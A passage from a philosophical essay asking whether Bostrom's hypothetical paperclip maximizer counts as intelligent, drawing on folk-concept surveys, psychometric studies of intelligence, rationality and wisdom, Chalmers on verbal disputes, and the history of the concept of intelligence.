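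The letters of recommendation fit this view. Sternberg predicted how intelligent each imaginary person would seem by averaging earlier ratings of the behaviours in the letter, and his predictions correlated .89 with the actual ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter lists four behaviours rated 8 for intelligence and a fifth, devotion to making paperclips, rated 3. The average is 7, which is one point lower than it would be without the fifth behaviour but still well above the middle of the scale. People might react more harshly to such a bizarre goal, since Sternberg tested only ordinary behaviours. But if they do judge in roughly this way, a stupid goal makes an agent a less typical example of intelligence without ruling it out as one, so "by definition" is too strong.

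In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 465 people in the United States and Canada who each gave five adjectives for a person who shows sound judgment. The most common were "intelligent", "smart", "thoughtful" and "wise". When the researchers asked another group about good judgment in a challenging situation, "calm" came first, but the same four words were all in the top six. People evidently think that those with good judgment are intelligent, but these answers don't establish the converse, that intelligent people have good judgment, which the critic of the paperclip maximizer needs.

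### Other languages

All of this evidence comes from English speakers in North America, and speakers of other languages classify mental abilities differently. For example, Westerners emphasize mental speed when they describe intelligence, but people in some other cultures do not (Sternberg and Kaufman, *Human Abilities*).

*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko et al., 2001) found that Luo speakers in a village in rural Kenya express the idea of intelligence mainly through four words, *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. These appear to form two groups, one concerned with cognitive competence and the other with social and emotional competence. Luo speakers use some of the same vocabulary for wise people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*, the philosopher Oruka, who interviewed Kenyan sages, approximated "sage" with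 the Luo word *japaro*, or "thinker". This word is closely related to *jang'ad rieko*, a professional adviser. Communities consult such people on both moral and practical questions.

A Luo speaker might therefore find it natural to say that a paperclip maximizer lacks much of what intelligence involves. But the two groups are still distinct, so a speaker could also say that someone has cognitive competence but not social competence. Respecting one's neighbours, or dealing with them skilfully, also differs from judging which final goals are worth having.

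The findings on Chinese conceptions are less consistent. *On Human Intelligence* reports that Yang and Sternberg found five factors in Taiwan in 1997: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. The last two suggest knowing when to display one's intellect and when to hide it. In 1994, Chen had found only nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory, a narrower conception than the American one. The results may differ because the studies reached different kinds of people or because they used different methods. Either way, they don't establish that Chinese speakers in general include social qualities in intelligence.

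### "Rational" and "reasonable"

The distinction between "rational" and "reasonable" comes closer to the dispute about goals. Economists usually call a person rational if she gets as much as possible of what she prefers, while lawyers call a person reasonable if she also takes account of other people and shared norms. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) tested whether laypeople draw the same distinction.

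The researchers first asked 239 online workers for three words to describe people who behave rationally and three for people who behave reasonably. The workers described both kinds of people as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they used words about logic and intelligence more often for the rational person, and words about morality and dealing with others more often for the reasonable one. If anything, these speakers associated intelligence more with pursuing one's own preferences than with considering other people's.

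The researchers then used games with money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In 303 of 387 answers, participants predicted that a reasonable person would cooperate, but in only 190 did they predict this of a rational person. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and participants expected a reasonable person to be more generous than a rational one. They also thought it reasonable but not kind to punish a partner who had failed to cooperate, so they didn't treat "reasonable" as another word for "kind".

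When people were asked to choose agents for negotiations, legal disputes and similar situations, they also tended to prefer a rational agent to act for themselves and a reasonable one to act for the other side. They seem to have understood that skill at pursuing a goal is useful to whoever has the goal but can be unwelcome to everyone else.

The pattern also appeared outside North America. In Pakistan, street merchants and rural people who lived mostly by barter expected the reasonable person to give more in the Dictator Game. Bank managers leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

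These results show that ordinary speakers have a concept of good judgment, which they call rationality, that is about as narrow as the economists', and a broader one, reasonableness. Neither quite covers judgment about final goals. In the game, a reasonable player shares the money more fairly, but no player considers whether money is worth wanting.

### What makes someone seem wise

Even if wisdom were part of what people mean by intelligence, it would be unclear how much this implied about goals, because ordinary speakers may not mean the same thing by "wise" as philosophers do. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked about 2,700 people to compare characters such as a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 75-year-old and a 12-year-old. Participants imagined each character facing a difficult choice with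 no clear right answer. They judged which characters would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each character was.

The answers varied along two main dimensions. One, which the researchers call reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, covers attention to feelings and humility about one's own views. Characters who seemed strong on one usually seemed strong on the other, but reflective orientation correlated more strongly with the wisdom ratings (.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (.23).

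Among characters who seemed equally reflective, the more socially and emotionally aware ones got slightly lower ratings for wisdom. For example, participants saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more aware of feelings, but they rated the scientist wiser. Awareness raised wisdom ratings only for characters who already seemed highly reflective, and the wisest characters scored high on both dimensions. The negative effect was clear in five of the eight regions studied, but not in the Americas or Morocco. The samples were not representative, and those in the Americas were university students, but the two dimensions appeared in every region.

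A paperclip maximizer could do well on the first dimension because it thinks before it acts, reasons logically, learns from experience and never gets angry. It would do badly on caring for others' feelings, so it would probably not be among the wisest. But the 19 characteristics describe how someone approaches a choice, not what they ultimately want, so someone with a stupid goal could still have much of what makes a person seem wise in this study.

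### What usage can settle

Evidence about usage can settle what speakers mean by "intelligent", and so whether calling an unwise machine intelligent is unusual. On the evidence so far, ordinary English speakers mean more by the word than Bostrom does, but their meaning probably doesn't exclude something with a worthless goal. That conclusion is tentative because it comes from descriptions of admirable people. None of these studies tested whether people would call a machine with a stupid goal intelligent. People may also use the word differently for machines, since someone who calls a chess program intelligent probably doesn't expect it to be a good listener.

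We can't determine what a machine would do from how people use the word "intelligent". Even if every English speaker refused to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent, its plans would work just as well. A Luo speaker and an English speaker might describe it differently, but if both knew its goal and its abilities, they should expect it to build the same factories.

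## Are intelligence, rationality and wisdom separate abilities in people?

People describe the ideal intelligent person and the ideal wise person in similar ways, but they could be mistaken about which qualities go together. Rafizadeh, for example, thinks the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. Psychologists can check such impressions by giving the same people several tests and seeing whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. If great intelligence reliably brought wisdom in humans, we would have some reason to expect the same of a machine.

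### Measuring intelligence and rationality

Intelligence tests consist of puzzles with a right answer. In one puzzle used in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021), the test-taker has to pick the odd one out from NLIK, PLIK, QLIK, THIK and VLIK. The answer is THIK, the only one without an L. People who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as vocabulary and mentally rotating a shape. Psychologists account for this pattern with a general factor called g (Kovacs, 2016). They calculate it by factor analysis, a way of finding what many sets of scores have in common.

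Tests of rationality also have right answers, but many of the questions are designed to suggest a wrong one. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

Other questions test whether people follow the laws of probability. Participants read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist, then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Another question asks how likely someone is to have skin cancer after testing positive, if 1% of people have it and the test is right 99.5% of the time. Out of 20,000 people,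 199 of the 200 with the disease test positive, but so do 99 of the 19,800 without it. The chance is therefore 199 in 298, or about 67%. People who answer 99.5% have ignored how rare the disease is.

### What intelligence tests miss

The bat and ball problem takes very little arithmetic, so many of the people who get it wrong could have solved it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains such mistakes by dividing deliberate thinking into two parts. The algorithmic mind handles tasks such as holding information in memory and suppressing a first impulse. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thought, including how much evidence she gathers before deciding. Stanovich thinks that intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind and largely miss the reflective one. Someone with an excellent algorithmic mind might still answer "10 cents" because she never stops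 to check. Stanovich calls the failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia.

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) tested part of this account in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*. Scores on the test, which includes the bat and ball problem, helped predict who would avoid other reasoning errors, even after controlling for cognitive ability. The researchers suggest that the test detects a tendency to save mental effort, which intelligence tests don't assess. But the test also requires some skill with numbers, so the result doesn't prove that habits of thought explain who avoids these errors.

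Some errors seem unrelated to intelligence. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases were unrelated to cognitive ability, including the mistake about Linda and the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. In a further experiment, more able people did avoid certain other errors, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

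The result for Linda depends on how researchers ask the question. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. For example, one group might estimate how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, and another how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller. If the second group gives higher estimates on average, the two groups together have made the mistake, though nobody saw both statements. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements together, and found a correlation of .39 between avoiding the mistake and scoring well on an intelligence test of visual patterns. So intelligence seems to help people avoid a mistake when the question draws attention to it, but not to help much with noticing the mistake unprompted. This is a reason to doubt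 that intelligence will correct stupid goals, because people don't usually see their own goals as problems to solve.

Myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own opinions when weighing evidence, is also relevant to goals. A woman with this bias who opposes a new tax will find more fault with the arguments for it than with equally poor arguments against it. Stanovich and West found that intelligence was almost unrelated to the bias among university students. Someone reconsidering a final goal has to fairly consider the case against what she already wants. If intelligence doesn't make people fairer to opinions they reject, it may not make them fairer to goals they reject either, though nobody tested this with goals.

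### Thin and broad rationality

Stanovich also distinguishes thin rationality from broad rationality. Thin rationality requires only that a person's actions serve her desires, given her beliefs. Broad rationality also requires that her beliefs fit the evidence and that her desires are worth having. A smoker who finds the cheapest cigarettes in town shows some thin rationality. If she asks whether she wants to be someone who craves cigarettes, she has started to evaluate that desire, which is part of broad rationality.

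Stanovich thinks that people need both kinds, but the questions about Linda, skin cancer and the bat and ball test whether people calculate well and form accurate beliefs, not whether their desires are worth having. Those skills are useful for pursuing any goal, so a paperclip maximizer could get every question right. Burgoyne and colleagues accordingly say that they are studying instrumental rationality.

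So these tests can't show whether intelligent people have better goals. Dysrationalia, at least as the tests detect it, is also a different problem from having a stupid goal, because someone who misjudges probabilities will be worse at getting what they want, whatever it is. A machine that was highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense would be skilled at prediction, so it could not be very prone to such failures.

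### How closely do intelligence and rationality go together?

*What intelligence tests miss* gives typical correlations of .20 to .35 between intelligence and tests of probabilistic or scientific reasoning. These figures may be too low, because many of the participants were university students. The LessWrong post *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* objects that these students came from the upper half of those who take the SAT, an American college admissions test.

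Testing only intelligent people makes the correlation between intelligence and rationality look weaker, just as height would seem to matter less in basketball if one studied only professional players. Suppose intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve and correlate at .50 in the whole population. Among people in the upper half for intelligence, the correlation would be only about .33.

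Unreliable tests also lower correlations, because a score that would change a lot from one set of questions to another can't closely match any other score. In one test, Burgoyne and colleagues had participants guess, for example, whether someone picked at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men was a man or a woman, given a description that suggested a man. The test's reliability was .46, where 1 would mean that its questions agreed perfectly. The reliability of their visual patterns test was .81. With tests this unreliable, even two identical abilities would show a correlation of only √(.46 × .81), or .61. The observed correlation was .33, and dividing it by .61 gives an estimate of .54 for the correlation between the abilities themselves.

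Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with unreliability by using latent variables, which are estimates of what several tests of the same ability have in common. Their sample was also more varied than most, with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Atlanta area, about half of whom had never been to college. The correlation between the latent variables for general intelligence and rationality was .54. When the researchers forced it to be 1 in their model, as it would be if the two were the same ability, the model fitted the data much worse. The rationality tests also had something in common that general intelligence did not explain.

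It is less clear what the tests had in common. Participants averaged less than one right answer out of ten on one logic test, and the latent variable mostly reflects two tests of probability. The researchers left out problems like the one about skin cancer because people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth on them. These results may mean, as the researchers mention, that no single ability underlies rational thinking. If so, whether rationality is separate from intelligence may depend on which kind of rational thinking is being tested.

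Other studies have found an even closer connection. Stanovich and his colleagues developed a much longer, 20-part test of rational thinking, and Burgoyne and colleagues report that its correlation with a short test of cognitive ability was about .70. The forum post *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability* describes a twin study in which Timothy Bates concluded that rationality is not a distinct ability and that tests of it are effective tests of general cognitive ability.

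A correlation of .54 leaves many exceptions. If both abilities follow a bell curve, about 68% of people with above-average intelligence will also be above average in rationality, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of .70, the figure rises to about 75%. Stanovich is therefore right that intelligent people can be irrational, although this is probably less common than his early results suggested. Even if Bates is right and the two are the same, the tests measure thin rationality. They would show that people who are good at puzzles are also good at reasoning about probabilities, but a critic of the paperclip maximizer needs to show that such people have better goals.

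### Measuring wisdom

Tests of wisdom come closer to that question. In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers agreed to define wisdom as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in situations that can affect other people. A wise person in this sense wants to pursue the truth and to balance her own interests with other people's, according to *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022). The definition therefore covers what people want as well as how they think. But the most common tests are older than the definition, and most of them focus on one or the other.

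The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin developed the best-known test of wisdom, the Berlin wisdom paradigm. Participants think aloud about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl wanting to get married immediately, and trained raters score what they say. The raters look for knowledge of human life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and awareness of uncertainty. Someone who says only that the girl is too young would probably score low. A better answer might ask whether people often marry at that age where she lives, why she is in such a hurry, and how she could keep her options open.

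Knowing how to live a good life should help people judge which goals are worth having. But raters also give credit for tolerating different values, which could reward people for withholding that judgment. A participant who heard about a man devoted to counting grains of sand might score higher for respecting his choice than for calling it a waste of a life. Tolerance is often wise, but it is not the same skill as telling good goals from bad ones.

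Grossmann's test of wise reasoning uses conflicts between people or groups. Participants might read a letter to an advice column and explain how they expect the conflict to develop. Raters score whether participants consider other people's perspectives, recognize that things may change, apply more than one rule or view of the world, admit the limits of their knowledge, look for a compromise, and expect or value a resolution. These habits are useful for mediating a conflict, but they don't include asking whether the parties' goals are worth pursuing.

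Dong and colleagues also point out that such tests probably measure people at their best, because the problems are difficult and encourage participants to try hard. The gold-mine swindler might do very well, since he is used to seeing things from a pensioner's point of view and could recommend a fair compromise to strangers without offering one to his victims. So a high score is better evidence that someone can reason wisely than that they tend to act on that reasoning, and wisdom about goals requires both.

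Questionnaires avoid this difficulty by asking people how they usually think and behave. For example, participants recall a conflict with a friend and rate how much they considered the friend's point of view. But wise people may rate themselves lower than foolish people do, because they are more aware of their own faults. Dong and colleagues found that people who scored high on some of these questionnaires also tended to score high on measures of wanting to make a good impression.

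Tests of wisdom do not agree closely. Their correlations are typically only .20 to .40, so a person could easily score high on one test and average on another. *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of several tests, attributes some of the confusion in the field to large differences between the theories behind the tests.

### Are intelligent people wiser?

Dong and colleagues combined the results of 16 articles and unpublished projects on wisdom and intelligence, and found an overall correlation of .12. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 54% of people with above-average intelligence will also score above average for wisdom. The table gives the results for some of the tests, along with their correlations with hedonic well-being (how happy people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives). An asterisk marks a result small enough to be due to chance.

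| Test of wisdom | Who judges | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with hedonic well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Raters | .22 | .10 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning | Raters | .05* | −.01* |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | The participants themselves | .08* | .32 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | The participants themselves | .09* | .26 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | The participants themselves | −.01* | .35 |

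Only the Berlin paradigm clearly correlates with intelligence. It rewards knowledge of life, and across all the tests, wisdom correlated more strongly with accumulated knowledge (.21) than with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (.07). The correlation may therefore come mainly from what people know and how well they express it. Unreliable tests and narrow samples could have lowered these figures, as they did for rationality. But only a very large correction would raise the .12 correlation enough to support a critic of the paperclip maximizer.

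Grossmann's team reported in *A route to well-being* (2012) that, in a random sample of Americans, people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. Intelligence had no connection with well-being. This suggests that wisdom benefits people in a way that intelligence doesn't, but the finding may not hold in general, because Grossmann's measure had no correlation with hedonic well-being in the combined results.

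The questionnaires are much more strongly linked to well-being, but part of that link may come from how they define wisdom. *Looking Beyond Linear*, a study of wisdom and well-being, notes that Monika Ardelt, who created the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, considers high well-being a core characteristic of very wise people. Cheerful people may also rate themselves higher on everything. And being happy doesn't show that someone's goals are good, since a person who swindles others can still be happy.

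*Wisdom and value orientations* took a more direct approach, comparing six measures of wisdom with a survey of how much people care about things such as power, security and the welfare of others. People who scored as wiser on two questionnaires, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, cared more about others and less about power and security. A third measure, an interview about a difficult event in the person's life, showed one clear connection with values, and the other three showed none. People who describe themselves as wise also tend to describe themselves as caring, but this is weak evidence that wise people have better goals.

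### Building good goals into the definition

Sternberg has tried to redefine intelligence to bring it closer to what matters in life. According to *The Behavioral Level of Emotional Intelligence and Its Measurement*, his earlier theory of "successful intelligence" included people's goals for their lives and work. Someone who is brilliant at test puzzles but never works out how to get anything she wants would have little successful intelligence. This definition is broader than g, but a swindler could still have plenty of successful intelligence, because it depends on achieving his own goals, whatever they are.

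In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), Sternberg starts from the old idea that intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment, and argues that humans now have to adapt to threats they have created together, such as climate change. Intelligence test scores rose for most of the twentieth century, but he doesn't think people became correspondingly better at dealing with such threats. He wants psychologists to judge intelligence by how people use it, including whether they use it for the common good. By that standard, the paperclip maximizer would clearly have low intelligence, since it uses its abilities to destroy the environment everyone else depends on.

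Critics of the paperclip maximizer can cite Sternberg's proposal as a definition by a leading psychologist, which is stronger support than ordinary usage provides. But if intelligence includes using one's abilities for the common good, researchers can't test whether intelligent people are more likely than others to do so, because it is true by definition. They would need a new word for skill at puzzles and plans to study whether people with that skill serve the common good. They would also have to agree on what the common good is before they could score anyone's answers.

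Stanovich agrees with Sternberg that intelligence tests leave out important kinds of thinking, but he doesn't share Sternberg's view that the concept of intelligence should include them. Keeping the concept narrow lets him describe some intelligent people as irrational, a condition he calls dysrationalia. The two psychologists could agree about every test result and still disagree about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

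### What human data imply about machines

A weak correlation shows that many people have one quality without much of the other. The results for wisdom are therefore evidence against expecting cleverer people to be much wiser, but they don't show that wisdom needs no intelligence. Perhaps everyone needs a certain amount of intelligence to become wise, and most people who have that much don't become wise. The correlation would then be low even though wisdom depended on intelligence.

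Correlations also measure only how people differ. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) warn that g describes differences across a population and need not correspond to any mechanism in an individual. Conversely, a mechanism that everyone has may not show up in the differences. Nearly all adults can think about their goals and change them. If this ability is part of human general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon suggest, psychologists who compare adults might never notice it. So their view could be true even if intelligence and wisdom were uncorrelated.

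A strong correlation would not settle the question either. If intelligence and wisdom went together in every human, the reason might be our upbringing or evolutionary history, which a machine need not share.

One of the firmest patterns in human psychology is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A psychologist would therefore expect someone who played chess as well as Deep Blue to have a decent vocabulary. Machines don't always fit this pattern. Deep Blue had no vocabulary, because its engineers built it only to play chess.

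## Is the dispute merely about words?

The dispute over the paperclip maximizer may be only about the word "intelligence", like the one between Stanovich and Sternberg. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over.

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to tell whether a dispute is merely about words. It starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being first in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel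 are at each moment, so they can disagree only about what the phrase means.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Such disputes can be hard to detect, because people often can't define the words they use. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists a whale is a fish, although he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about all of a whale's anatomy without either having a clear definition of "fish".

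Chalmers's test avoids relying on definitions by banning the contested word and its synonyms, then asking the parties to state some part of their disagreement without them. If they can, and what they state is not just a quarrel about another word, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet", because they already agree about Pluto's size and orbit. But people who argue over whether someone is a murderer can usually go on arguing about what he did.

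The test can mislead if the banned word is so basic that no other words can replace it. A Kantian and a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) may disagree about whether an act is right. If they can't use "right", "ought" or any other moral word, they may be unable to state their disagreement, but that doesn't show they had none. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes and thinks they are rare. "Intelligent" is unlikely to give rise to them, since people who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent can say a great deal about what it does without using the word.

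### Banning "intelligent"

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the contested word with two new terms, one for each side's definition. Here, "planning skill" means what Bostrom means by intelligence, and "skill-plus" means both planning skill and wisdom about goals. The table shows what each side would probably say if nobody could use "intelligent", "smart" or "stupid".

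| Claim | People who define intelligence narrowly | People who define it broadly |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip maximizer in the story has great planning skill | Agree | Agree |
| The paperclip maximizer in the story lacks skill-plus | Agree | Agree |
| Great planning skill can go with a worthless goal | Usually agree | Some agree and some don't |
| A mind with broad competence would tend to give up a worthless goal | Often doubt it | Often expect it |
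| People should build and honour skill-plus rather than planning skill alone | Differ among themselves | Usually agree |

The first two rows are enough to settle the dispute over whether a paperclip maximizer is intelligent. If the critic means that the machine lacks skill-plus, Bostrom can agree, because he chose paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal. If the critic means that the machine lacks planning skill, he has misread the story, because the machine takes over the earth in it.

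Someone might protest that the two sides still disagree about which of the two abilities is *really* intelligence. Chalmers, who expects this reaction in many philosophical disputes, replies that the remaining question may be how most people use the word, which surveys can investigate, or which ability best fits our ordinary concept of intelligence, which is a question for psychologists. We would learn nothing new about the machine by answering either question. He recommends asking what we want the concept for. We need to know about a machine's planning skill to predict what it could bring about, and whether it has skill-plus to decide whether to take its advice on how to live.

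There may be more than two abilities to distinguish. Müller and Cannon separate instrumental intelligence from general intelligence, but their general intelligence is not the same as skill-plus. Someone who thinks for years about whether to count sand, and decides to count it faster, has general intelligence in their sense but not skill-plus.

### What the parties still disagree about

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that great planning skill can go with a worthless goal, and this claim can be stated in full without the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have superhuman instrumental ability and no other kind of intelligence. They have a significant worry about this, though, because so much ability would seem to require understanding people, their intentions and their ethical thinking. A strong moral realist might deny that such a machine is possible. Defining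 "intelligence" would not settle the matter. Somebody would have to build such a machine, which would be unwise, or show that some part of planning depends on having good goals.

The parties can also disagree about whether broadly competent agents tend to revise their goals. Suppose a hundred laboratories each built a machine that could do everything human experts do and carelessly gave it a stupid goal. Someone who thinks competence leads to reflection might expect ninety of the machines to drop their goals. Someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument that agents use their present goals to judge whether to change them might expect nearly all of the machines to keep theirs. Both could accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and disagree only about how common such machines would be.

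The question of which ability people ought to build and honour also remains, because it concerns what is worth wanting. An engineer who needs a delivery route doesn't need a machine that judges whether the parcels are worth delivering. A government considering letting a machine set its budget might want one with skill-plus or no machine at all. Two people could agree about everything that each kind of machine would do and still disagree about which to build, or about which ability schools should give prizes for.

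This question may lead to what Chalmers calls a bedrock dispute. Nothing can have skill-plus unless some final goals are more worth having than others, and some people deny that any are. If we also banned "worth", "good" and "ought", a moral realist and a sceptic might have no words left to state their disagreement, but on Chalmers's account that would not make it verbal. So banning "intelligent" removes one confusion but doesn't turn the whole dispute into an engineering question.

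### Arguing over a word on purpose

People who understand all this may still argue about what to call "intelligent" without being confused. Chalmers accepts that a verbal question can have serious consequences, for example in law. If a treaty banned machines "more intelligent than humans", a company with a paperclip maximizer would benefit from the broad definition, since its lawyers could argue that a machine with such a silly goal was not intelligent.

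Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that such disputes are common and often worth having. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They have both tasted it and agree about how hot it is. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so by arguing about the word, Oscar and Callie are deciding whether to add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a dispute in which people press for their own view of how to use a word by using it that way.

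People can also have this kind of negotiation over words whose meanings seem fixed. Plunkett and Sundell borrow a case from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a heated radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast he was and which races he had won. One side used "athlete" in a sense that could include animals and the other did not, so each could be saying something true in its own sense. They disagreed about which sense to use, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of recognition.

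Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the topic of a dispute from the motive for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together. Someone who refuses to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent may likewise be arguing about how to use the word "intelligent" because he doesn't want people to admire or trust such a machine.

Those who insist on calling the machine intelligent may have the same motive as those who refuse to, which is to stop people from deferring to a clever machine. Yudkowsky devised the example for people who had gone from thinking "it is smarter" to thinking "it deserves to win". One way to block this inference is to withhold the word "intelligent" from anything with worthless goals, and the Vatican does something like this. Another is to use the word freely but insist that it is not a compliment, as Bostrom does when he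 defines intelligence as skill that can serve any goal.

Sternberg's proposal to count service to the common good as part of intelligence looks like what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a persuasive definition. As Plunkett and Sundell explain, Stevenson thought that people in many seemingly ordinary disputes are trying to change what a word describes while keeping the approval or disapproval that goes with it. If universities accepted Sternberg's definition and kept competing for intelligent students, they would start to look for students who cared about the common good.

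Marques disputes this account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. She seems right that it isn't necessary here. If everyone agreed to reserve "intelligent" for skill-plus, they could still disagree about whether to build machines that have only planning skill. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, allows that some disputes about value are metalinguistic, but objects that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a term on the basis of its existing social role. The objection has some force for "intelligent", because the word's prestige explains why people fight over it but gives no reason to think that either ability deserves that prestige.

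### Does "intelligent" describe or praise?

These negotiations matter more if the word itself expresses approval. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling a man cruel describes how he treats others and also condemns it. It would be strange to add that there was nothing wrong with his cruelty. Plunkett and Sundell say, roughly, that a thick term applies to something only if it meets both descriptive and evaluative criteria. They mention that Väyrynen disagrees. He thinks only the descriptive criteria belong to the meaning of such terms, so on his view the praise or blame must come from somewhere else.

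"An intelligent torturer" sounds natural, unlike "a compassionate torturer", which suggests that "intelligent" is not thick in a way that requires good goals. A prisoner might warn another, "Be careful with that one, he's intelligent," without meaning to praise him. The word resembles "strong" in this respect. People usually like to be strong, but strength makes a torturer more dangerous.

The phrase shows that if calling someone intelligent is praise, the praise doesn't extend to the person's goals. It could still be praise, because praise can be limited. We can admire a torturer's mind and detest everything he does with it, just as we can admire the voice of a singer who beats his children.

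A torturer is also a poor example for this argument, because his goals are wicked but not pointless. He may want information or power, and we can see why. A closer comparison is a gifted woman who has spent forty years counting grains of sand. People would probably call her life a waste of a fine mind, which they could hardly do if they thought her goal showed that she didn't have one.

Calling a decision intelligent, unlike calling a person intelligent, seems to imply approval. If someone says that torturing the prisoner was "an intelligent decision", listeners will suspect him of approving, unless he adds "from the regime's point of view". Similarly, few people would call the woman's decision to devote her life to sand an intelligent one, even if they called her intelligent. This may explain some of the broad definition's appeal. A critic who hears that a machine has decided to turn the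 earth into paperclips reasonably thinks the decision unintelligent, and concludes that the machine is unintelligent too. That doesn't follow, because intelligent people make unintelligent decisions. These claims about usage are judgments of what sounds natural in English, and a survey could overturn them.

### What people have used the word for

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, calls intelligence a thick concept, but he has a different kind of evaluation in mind. He argues that people have used the concept to justify ruling over others.

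Cave begins his history in Greece, where Plato thought that philosophers should be kings and Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power more by inheritance or divine right than by intelligence, and they valued virtues such as piety above mental ability. He says this changed from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted a replacement for hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted an excuse for conquest. Both could use the idea that superior minds ought to govern inferior ones.

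The word "intelligence" was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread along with attempts to rank people. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special education. American eugenicists turned his test into a way of ranking everybody, and during the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million recruits. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to claim that what he called the Nordic race was the most intelligent. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

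Cave takes no position on whether modern intelligence research is sound, but he thinks the history affects how people talk about AI. For example, he quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists claiming that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence." Cave replies that this seems false unless the word covers every human talent. Chalmers's test supports him. Replacing "intelligence" with "planning skill" leaves out the kindness and hard work that civilization also needs, while replacing it with a term for every human talent makes the claim nearly empty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also finds values in the ambition to build human-level AI, which it traces both to ideas about human intelligence and to technology.

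Cave also suggests that the history helps explain the fear of superintelligence, because people whose privileges rest on a claim to superior intellect have the most to lose from a machine with a better claim. This may be true of some of those who worry, but their motives have no bearing on whether they are right.

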